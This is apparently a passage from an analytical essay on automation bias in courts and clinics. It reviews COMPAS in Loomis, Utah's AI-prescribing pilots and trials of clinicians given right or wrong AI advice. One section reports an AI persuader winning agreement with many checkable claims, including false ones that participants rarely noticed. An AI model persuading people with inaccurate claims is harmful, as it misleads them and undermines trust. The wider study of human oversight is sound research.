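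The order of events is better evidence than a judge's view of his own motives. If he had really settled the outcome before he opened the chatbot, its answers can't have changed his mind, although they may have changed how he explained the outcome. A court could check the order by comparing the time of the chat with the times of the saved drafts. But most judges who use a tool want its help before they decide, and the Colombian reasoning wouldn't show that they had decided independently.

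### How people judge a brief human review

Courts also depend on the public accepting their rulings. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a human the final say makes machine rulings seem fairer. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

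Participants thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. When a human reviewed the recommendation and kept the final say, the difference disappeared, even if the review was minimal. According to an abstract of an earlier version, published by the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025), participants were randomly assigned to read about either a thorough or a brief review.

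Human review removed the whole difference between human and machine courts among White and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants also saw a smaller difference to begin with. One possible explanation is that people who trust human judges less are less reassured when a judge checks the machine, but the abstracts don't report a test of this.

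*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the chance to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair it seemed. If that result is right, a defendant may care more about being able to contest a risk score than about whether a judge has looked at it.

Defenders of the final-say view can cite the experiments by Chen and colleagues to argue that people want a person to be in charge and answerable, and don't mind if that person uses software. A short review can also be adequate, since an easy case may need only a few minutes. On this reading, courts could use algorithms to work faster without losing public trust.

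Critics can point out that participants gave a cursory review about as much credit as a careful one. A court could therefore cut its reviews to almost nothing without looking less fair or facing public pressure to do better. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

The two sides disagree about why perceived fairness matters. If it matters because people obey courts they consider fair, the result favours the defenders. If it matters mainly as a sign that a procedure is fair, the result favours the critics, because people's ratings hardly responded to the feature that was supposed to make the procedure fair. The critics' view seems the better basis for a legal standard, because participants rated descriptions of procedures, and their ratings could not show whether the judge would have noticed a wrong recommendation.

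### From approval to sampling in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which software prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The software analyses photographs of the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). It can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and it refers severe or complex cases to a doctor.

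The physician's role shrinks in three stages. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. For the next 400, the software issues each prescription and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample.

On the final-say view, the physician decides on the 100th prescription, because she can refuse it, and the software decides on the 101st. This difference matters to the patient. If the software overlooks an allergy, a physician in the first stage can stop the prescription, while one in the second stage may discover the mistake only after the patient has started using the cream. In the last stage, she may never see that patient's file, and her review mainly checks whether the software is working properly.

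But the software may do the same thing for both patients. How much the 101st patient lost when the physician stepped back depends on how carefully the physician had reviewed the first 100 prescriptions, even though the formal stages are the same either way. The patient lost very little if the physician had approved all 100 after a glance at each, but a good deal if the physician had examined every photograph and rejected eight prescriptions.

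How the physician works in the first stage also affects what the state can learn from the pilot. If she rejects none of the 100 prescriptions, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit), even if she would have caught every mistake. With no rejections in 500, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. But if she approved prescriptions out of habit, the state could learn almost nothing about the software's accuracy from the same record. It could then mistake her deference for evidence that her review is no longer needed.

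An earlier Utah pilot, which began in January 2026, followed a similar pattern with a system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The state's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), described the programme as letting an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making". "Participate" understates the system's role in the last stage, when physicians never see about nine in ten renewals.

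In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the renewal pilot in a letter to the state's AI office. The board strongly recommended suspending it, as the law firm Hooper Lundy reports in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that each of these agreements is "a controlled test" of safety and governance. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, thinks the state has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't necessarily oppose this, but wants such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those doctors must meet.

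Nolla's contract with the state also separates responsibility for a decision from making it, which the final-say view usually treats together. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company twelve months of relief from certain rules, without the state's endorsement. In return, the company may not use its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for harm that the software's outputs cause. A patient with a bad reaction to a cream would therefore have someone to hold responsible, even if no person had decided to prescribe it.

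## The view that useful advice always influences

Hospitals buy diagnostic software expecting it to change some diagnoses, and courts adopt risk scores expecting them to improve some rulings. If an aid that changed no decisions would be useless, then every useful aid influences some decisions, and no stable line separates assisting a decision from making it. Ben Green (2022) raises this problem with *Loomis* in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The Wisconsin court wanted scores to inform sentences without determining them, but a score can only improve sentencing if it changes some sentences.

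Decision theory supports this view. The value of information is the expected result of choosing after seeing it, minus the expected result of choosing without it. If the same choice is best whatever the information turns out to be, that value is zero. Suppose a physician orders a scan whenever she thinks the chance of a clot is above 2%, and she puts this patient's chance at 10%. A tool that could only move her estimate to somewhere between 4% and 30% is worthless for this decision, because she would order the scan anyway. If the tool could lower her estimate to 1%, it would have value, but only because she might then decide not to scan.

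The argument doesn't cover tools that people buy for reasons other than changing decisions. A program that transcribes hearings saves a clerk time even if every ruling stays the same. The argument also shows only that a useful tool has some influence, not that it has much. A tool that changes one diagnosis in 500 may be worth buying if that change saves a life. Lawmakers could still set a threshold for material influence, as they do for speed, though the AI Act's definition contains no number.

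Among people who accept the argument, critics of decision support say the law should stop treating a human signature as protection. Defenders say the law shouldn't count influence as a harm, since influence is the whole purpose of a good tool.

### Why people follow an output

The idea that precise numbers carry special authority is mostly conjecture. A risk of "63%" looks like a measurement, even if the data behind it only support "more likely than not". Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that computer recommendations may have "an air of rationality or infallibility", but he takes this from other literature and doesn't test it. Pathologists did move about halfway towards a tool's estimate, but comparing advice with no advice can't separate the effect of an exact figure from the effect of any advice at all.

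If the court administration adopts a score and puts it in every file, a judge may assume that somebody has checked it. In Wisconsin, that assumption would have been wrong, because nobody had validated COMPAS for the state. *Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) reports experiments in the Netherlands in which participants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. This result is evidence against special deference to algorithms, but not against deference to whatever an institution endorses. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype. Civil servants in a later experiment, run shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, did not show this pattern.

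There is better evidence that people follow advice because agreeing saves effort. Skitka's students often followed the monitor when it contradicted the gauges, even though they knew the gauges were always right. Ruschemeier (2023), in *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector*, argues that the risk grows where people routinely make many similar decisions. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, reports Green as saying that reviewers often have many cases and are "on a tight schedule". Overriding the advice usually takes more work than agreeing, since the official has to find a different answer and may have to justify it in writing. It is a separate question how much of the laboratory effect persists among trained professionals who are accountable for the result.

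A pre-written draft adds a default, and people tend to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. This is well documented for choices such as enrolling in a pension. Unlike an employee who never fills in a form, a judge editing a draft judgment has a duty to read it and must sign it. The default probably affects her too, but we can't tell from the pension research by how much.

Selection is especially hard to resist because people cannot weigh a document they have never seen. In the sepsis experiment, physicians chose good treatments much less often when a list of "options to avoid" wrongly included them. This is direct evidence from professionals, although on written cases. Selection can also happen earlier. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes automated triage, which determines the type or quality of human judgement a case receives. If software marks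 a benefits claim as simple, the claim may go to a junior clerk for two minutes. Even a clerk who judges it independently may miss what a specialist would have found.

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, traces this kind of authority to the definition of the problem, which turns need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability. Before a judge reads "risk of missing court: high", someone has decided that the tool should predict missing court, and perhaps that arriving a day late counts as missing it.

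Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests, again without testing the idea, that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A judge who releases a man with a high risk score may be blamed publicly if he kills someone, but if she detains him, nobody will ever know whether he would have been harmless. If fear of blame explains much of what judges do, they should depart from low scores more readily than from high ones, because only mistaken releases become public. The pattern should be weaker among physicians, who can be sued for either a missed clot or a needless operation. This is conjecture, but court records could contradict it.

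### What fluent reasons can do, and to whom

An LLM can give many reasons for its answer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI moved them 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had chosen the topics. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

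The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accuracy mattered little, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

These results don't show how much an LLM can influence a physician. The participants had no patient, no professional training in the subject and no responsibility for what followed. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, which the developer of a diagnostic tool has no obvious reason to do. The policy questions were matters of opinion, and participants had nothing like a patient's chart to check the claims against. The AI's advantage was also smaller among participants who knew more about the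 issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), and a specialist knows far more about her field than most members of an online panel know about policy.

Still, the advantage among the better informed did not disappear. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that fading would do little to help a defendant whose judge rules an hour after reading the file. The experiments are good evidence that many fluent claims can persuade whether or not they are true, but very weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a clinic or a court.

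### The case against relying on a reviewer

Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He finds that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They have trouble recognising wrong outputs, and some of their overrides make decisions worse. A score may also shift their attention, so that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending gives that risk more weight relative to everything else she should consider, even if she doubts the number.

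The second flaw, which follows from the first, is that a rule requiring oversight makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt without improving it. If the tool then harms someone, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who signed. *Loomis* fits this description rather well. The court allowed a score whose weights were secret, on condition that judges read some warnings and kept the final say. Without that condition, the court would have found it harder to avoid asking whether the score was good enough to use at all.

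Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the oversight it proposes works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Oversight that is poor on average can still be useful. A judge who catches one absurd score in 200 has helped one defendant. This doesn't undermine Green's proposal, which keeps the judge but requires the agency to show that she makes the difference it attributes to her. A harder objection is that officials working without an algorithm never had to pass such a test. If the agency can't afford to gather the evidence, it may go on making worse decisions without the algorithm.

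Ruschemeier says European law recognises two kinds of decision, fully automated and human, and so overlooks the large group in between. Her example is software that suggests job placements to officials. One such tool can affect far more people than any single official could, so even a small tendency to follow its suggestions affects many decisions. The SCHUFA ruling has since brought scores under Article 22 of the GDPR, but only when they play a determining role.

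With Lukas Hondrich, Ruschemeier has developed the argument using research from psychology. Their project description, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem* (2024), still treats decision support as outside Article 22. Their poster, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Verifizierbarkeit als minimale Anforderung für Human Oversight*, makes the ability to verify an output the minimum requirement for human oversight. They trace automation bias to how hard the system is to verify, how able its users are to verify it, and the conditions in which they work. Strength in one of these factors, they add, can't compensate for weakness in another. An expert with plenty of time can't verify a score if its weights are secret, and a clerk with two minutes per file can't verify even a fully transparent one. If they are right, a law that requires only transparency, or only training, will often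 fail.

Ji argues that the official's judgement is only part of the matter, and that the person subject to the decision needs room to "understand, question, and reshape" it. A judge might think hard about a COMPAS score and give it exactly the weight it deserves, and Loomis would still have been unable to challenge how Northpointe calculated it. Conversely, a judge might follow a score blindly, but the defendant could see every input, find the mistake and get a new hearing. Ji's paper is philosophical, deals mainly with life choices such as careers, and does not test the claim. The idea also works better for a prisoner with months to appeal than for a patient in an emergency department, but it identifies a harm that no switch rate would detect.

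### When following the tool helps the patient

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system simulates a panel of clinical experts. It selects questions about the patient's history and tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

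The Korean reporter Park (2026) writes in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without them. On a set of American emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Suppose the rates of 83% for the tool and 36% for the physician held for the same 100 patients. The tool would be right and the physician wrong about at least 47 of them. She alone could be right about at most 17, because the tool is wrong about only 17. If she ignored the tool to protect her independence, 47 more patients would be misdiagnosed than if she always followed it. A legal test that rewarded low influence would reward that choice. In such cases, defenders of the view can fairly say that the main danger is a physician who ignores the tool.

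The study compared the AI with physicians but did not test physicians using the AI, so it can't show how many of those 47 patients would benefit, or whether a physician could recognise the 17 cases in which the tool was wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes. Park cites criticism that the physicians were generalists or internists, while specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. A journal chooses such cases because they are unusual, and a system that excels at them could still send too many patients with strained muscles for scans. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which may answer some of these questions.

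The accuracy defence also implies that the physician's review adds little safety, which its supporters may not like. If she should nearly always follow the tool, most of the burden of ensuring safety falls on whoever tested it before she got it. Green starts from the opposing position and reaches the same conclusion. Both positions make evidence gathered before adoption more important than final human approval.

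### Why accuracy counts for less in court

A diagnosis is right or wrong whatever the physician thinks of it, and a later test or an autopsy can often show which, but no test can show that eight years was the correct sentence. Even if a score predicts reoffending well, the judge also has to consider what the offender deserves and how prison would affect his children, and judges can reasonably disagree about both.

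Courts also owe people reasons. *What is wrong with automation bias* (2026) argues that deference is troubling because it interferes with operators' autonomy and with their duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. On this account, a judge who defers to an accurate score has failed in her duty even if she would have ruled the same way alone. Administrative law has a similar rule. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (2024) explains that British civil servants with a statutory discretion may act unlawfully if they let an in-house algorithm restrict that discretion or if they hand it over to a software developer.

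Giving reasons can also make decisions seem fairer. Henning and Langenbach (2024) found this effect in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, which reports experiments with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision. The experiments measured perceived fairness, and a fluent invented reason might increase it just as much.

The contrast between medicine and law is one of degree. Patients need reasons too, since they have to consent to treatment. Some questions in court do have correct answers, such as whether a cited precedent exists or when a time limit expired, and a judge would help nobody by resisting an accurate tool on those. If two judges would treat the same bail file differently, a shared score might also make the outcome for some defendants depend less on which judge they get, although a score can be consistent and still be bad.

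### Where the views part

The positions differ on whether professionals defer to a tool's output, whether human review can be effective, and whether a tool's legal treatment should depend on its purpose or its effect.

| View | Do professionals defer? | Can review be effective? | What should count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's task settles it (EU exemption) | Presumed where a tool recommends | Perhaps, but review earns no exemption | Purpose |
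| A reviewable recommendation is advice (FDA) | Likely when time is short | Yes, with visible reasons and enough time | Purpose, including the intended chance to review |
| Whoever has the final say decides | Not usually, if they can depart from the output | Yes | Authority and responsibility |
| Influence makes oversight unreliable (critics) | Often | Only if evidence shows it | Effect on decisions and on people's ability to contest them |
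| Influence is the benefit (defenders) | They should, when the tool is better | Less important than accuracy | Effect on outcomes |

The first two disagreements are largely empirical, and the answers may differ for radiologists and bail judges. The third is partly about values, because two people could agree on every switch rate and still disagree about whether a company should be held responsible for how strangers respond to its tool.

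## Whether clinicians follow wrong output

Clinicians make more mistakes when the output they see is wrong than when it is right. Experiments with scans, tissue slides and written cases all show this, but their estimates of the effect vary widely. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points when the software was wrong. In another, pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the tool's wrong one in 0.2% of all readings. Much of the difference comes from how often the tool was wrong and which decisions the researchers counted.

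### Scans and heart tracings before LLMs

Long before LLMs existed, radiologists used software that marks suspicious areas on scans. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which wrong marks made some radiologists miss cancers they had found unaided. A rare result from patient care comes from a study of heart tracings described in *Black Box Warning*. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

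*Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail the best-known imaging experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

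Experience helped, but even the experts misread most of the scans that came with wrong suggestions. However, the researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high error rate for a product a hospital would buy. The right suggestions may also have raised accuracy, which would explain part of the fall when the suggestions were wrong.

The effect may not be specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had.

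### The Qazi trial of optional advice

Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion on every scan, but physicians who use a chatbot usually decide whether to consult it and may know its weaknesses. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in that position in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and has since appeared in a journal.

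The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with conventional reference sources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the physicians and left the recommendations unmodified for the other half. Graders didn't know which group each physician was in. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025).

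| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures come from the preprint. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

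The 14-point difference probably understates the effect of wrong advice on physicians who read it. Because use was voluntary, the average includes physicians who never looked at the advice and so can't have been misled by it. It also covers all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points, and about 40 among the 70% of physicians who consulted the tool. This calculation is rough because the physicians who looked may have differed from those who didn't.

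The other reason is that nobody made these physicians use the tool. They had the case in front of them, other sources to check and about 12 minutes per case. The tool's errors still lowered their scores, even though they were free to ignore its advice. That freedom is central to the view that whoever has the final say makes the decision. Their training didn't prevent the drop either, though the trial had no untrained group and so can't show whether the training helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial, with errors in half the cases, in which accuracy cues raised scores by 7.6 points.

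No group in the trial worked without AI. The registration treats the difference in scores as a measure of automation bias, but some physicians would have got the three altered cases wrong on their own. Sound advice might have corrected them, so they scored lower without it, even though the flawed advice may not have changed their minds. The trial therefore gives good evidence that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but none on whether physicians do worse with partly wrong advice than with no tool.

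### Pathologists who gave up a correct judgement

A clearer measure of harm is how often clinicians who were right without AI are wrong after seeing its output. Rosbach and colleagues measured this in their tumour-cell study, in which the experts judged 20 images without AI and again with it at least two weeks later. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test.

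In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (about 7%), an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold switched to the wrong side, where the tool's estimate was. In 29 others, the tool's correct estimate led an expert to fix an error. By this count the tool did slightly more harm than good, yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had it. Both can be true because an estimate that moves from 60% to 50% may become much more accurate without crossing the threshold.

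The experts gave good advice more weight than bad advice, but bad advice still influenced them. The tool's figure had a weight of 0.74 in their final estimates when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

Half the estimates had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 reversals in 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, but the final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. The experts also relied more on the tool overall when they were short of time. This partly supports the FDA's concern about urgent decisions, although a countdown on each image is different from a day with too many samples. More experienced experts relied on the tool somewhat less, which protects against bad advice but may also mean ignoring good advice.

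The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the tool was right and no harmful reversal was possible, so the rate among estimates at risk must have been higher. But people who estimate the same image twice often give different answers, so without a second round that also had no AI, nobody can tell how many of the 38 would have crossed the threshold anyway.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI tool's naturally occurring errors. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without the tool, four weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 91.7% with the tool and 83.2% without it. The tool was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings (2.3%), probably on the same 15 cases for all eight pathologists.

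The final diagnosis matched the tool's wrong answer in 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the tool, so the agreement rate overstates over-reliance. In the other 12, the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to the tool's wrong one. Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings. However, the pathologist was right alone and the tool was wrong in at most 39 readings, and the 12 are at least three in ten of those. Harm was rare mainly because the tool was seldom wrong, and much less because the pathologists caught its mistakes.

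### Good advice that physicians ignored

Clinicians also reject output that is right. The standard example is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), in which fifty American physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. They used conventional sources, either alone or with an LLM. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval, −4 to 8). When the researchers ran the LLM alone, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

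So the physicians mostly failed to use the LLM's useful answers. They often dismissed valid suggestions and used the chatbot like a search engine, typing short questions instead of entering the whole case, according to *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning*. This makes it hard to describe deference as the normal response to a fluent chatbot.

Later trials mostly found a benefit:

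- In a trial of 92 physicians who decided how to manage five complex cases, those with GPT-4 scored significantly higher, as NEJM Clinician reports. They also took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).
- In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.
- In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed the study. Those with an LLM scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

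In the Pakistani trial, the LLM alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. Neither of the other two trials showed that physicians with AI did better than AI alone.

Two differences could explain why the benefit was so much larger in Pakistan than in the first American trial. The Pakistani physicians were trained to use LLMs, and they had more room to improve, since the Americans already scored 74% without help. The trials don't separate these explanations.

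The lung pathologists also ignored good advice. With the tool, they got about 8% of readings wrong, or more than 400. The tool was wrong in at most 94 of those, so it must have shown the right answer in over 300. In that trial, rejecting correct output caused many more errors than accepting wrong output.

### When the gains outweigh the losses

A tool can change whether a physician is right in two main kinds of case: those where she would be wrong alone and the tool is right, and those where she would be right alone and the tool is wrong. Let G and H be the shares of all cases that belong to each kind. Let a be the fraction of G in which she adopts the right advice, and b the fraction of H in which she gives up her right answer. Then

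net change in accuracy = a × G − b × H.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured all four quantities. They recruited 46 physicians from 21 countries and asked each of them 16 dermatology questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own.

In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the LLM was right, and physicians adopted its answer in 110 of them (64.3%). In another 48, the physician was right at first and the LLM was wrong, and physicians gave up their answer in 17 (35.4%). The formula gives a gain of (110 − 17)/736, or 12.6 points. The actual gain was 11.8 points, from 70.8% to 82.6%, because physicians also gave up six right answers that the LLM had not contradicted.

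G minus H equals the tool's accuracy minus the physician's. If the tool and the physician are equally accurate, her accuracy improves as long as she adopts right advice more often than she gives in to wrong advice. If she does both equally often, her accuracy improves only if the tool is more accurate than she is.

The table applies these rates, rounded to 65% and 35%, to 1,000 cases. It assumes the tool is as likely to be wrong on cases the physician finds easy as on cases she finds hard.

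| Tool's error rate | Physician right in 700 alone: gained, lost | Net | Physician right in 900 alone: gained, lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 185, 12 | +173 | 62, 16 | +46 |
| 10% | 176, 25 | +151 | 59, 32 | +27 |
| 30% | 137, 74 | +63 | 46, 95 | −49 |
| 50% | 98, 123 | −25 | 33, 158 | −125 |

The first physician benefits until the tool is wrong about 44% of the time, and the second until it is wrong about 17% of the time. A tool that helps a struggling junior physician can therefore harm an expert who responds to advice in the same way, because the expert makes fewer errors that good advice could correct and gives more right answers that bad advice could change.

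This also helps to interpret the Qazi trial, in which half the advice given to one group was wrong. When half the advice is wrong, the first physician in the table gives 220 fewer correct answers per 1,000 than when all of it is right, but only 25 fewer than with no tool. So even if she does much worse with bad advice than with good advice, using the tool may cause only a small net harm, or a benefit if she resists wrong advice a little better.

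Tools and physicians often fail on the same difficult cases, as the lung pathologists did, which makes both the gains and the losses smaller than the table's assumptions imply. Physicians may also check a tool less once they have seen it succeed many times, so b could rise as errors become rare. But even if the physicians in the table followed every wrong output, they would still gain 150 and 17 correct answers from a tool with a 5% error rate.

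The calculation counts all errors equally, but a missed clot in the lung is worse than a needless scan. Chanda's physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. To cancel the benefit, the new errors would have to be, on average, nearly five times as harmful as the corrected ones. In the lung trial, with 477 gains and 32 losses, they would have to be about 15 times as harmful.

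The estimate of b is the weakest number here. It rests on 48 decisions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 49%. It also varied greatly with how convincing the advice looked. Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought a source supported the LLM, and in 2 of 25 when they didn't. The physicians also answered each question before they saw the advice, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the question twice.

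### Evidence from working clinics

Most of these results come from written cases or stored images, where a participant's mistake could not harm a patient. The results could overstate deference, because people may check less carefully when nothing is at stake. They could also understate it, because participants had no patients waiting and no interruptions.

Planted errors distort the results more predictably. When the advice is wrong in half the cases, the average loss per case is much larger than it would be with a good tool. But people who see many errors may become suspicious, so they could be less likely to follow a given wrong output than people in a clinic where errors are rare.

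The largest trial in real practice took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without an LLM. The LLM read the notes as an officer entered them and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

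Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the LLM group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. Reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the LLM group's notes as better.

A panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, in which the LLM in effect disagreed with what the officer had written. The panel rated 4.2% of the advice as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Because officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, they must have set aside some or all of it in at least 521 of the unjustified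 decisions.

In these clinics, then, underuse of sound advice was the more common problem. But 42 examples are too few to estimate reliably how well the officers spotted unsafe advice. The trial's design may also have protected them, because they wrote down their own view before the LLM commented on it. Agweyu and colleagues say that the trial could not detect rare serious harms, and that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

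An earlier study in the same clinics, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits. It found that clinicians with a similar tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of its authors work for the clinics or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. In October 2026, a systematic review by Jain, Wu and Wang, *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, still described the effects of such tools on decisions and patients as uncertain.

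Another real-world trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The researchers could not tell from physicians' notes which physicians had used its reports, and they call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt its content. That seems too strong, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out, and the comparison did not single out cases where the chatbot was wrong.

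### A trial that hides the output at random

The missing study would test a tool in ordinary practice, where its errors occur naturally. The tool would produce an output for every patient, but the clinician would see it in only a random half of cases. Experts who hadn't seen the output would establish the right diagnosis from tests and follow-up. In the cases where the tool was wrong, researchers could then compare the diagnoses clinicians made with and without the output. The difference in accuracy would show the harm from wrong advice, and the same comparison in the other cases would show the benefit from right advice.

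The researchers would not have to plant errors or ask clinicians to commit to an answer first, but they would need a large study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%, they would need about 350 wrong outputs in each group. If 4.2% of outputs were wrong, as among the Kenyan red alerts, that would take about 17,000 cases in total, and more after allowing for each clinician seeing many patients. Pathology and heart tracings would be good places to start, because specialists can re-read the same slide or tracing later.

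To measure habituation as well, the trial should last long enough for clinicians to get used to the tool and should include colleagues who never have access to it.

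## Whether judges follow algorithmic output

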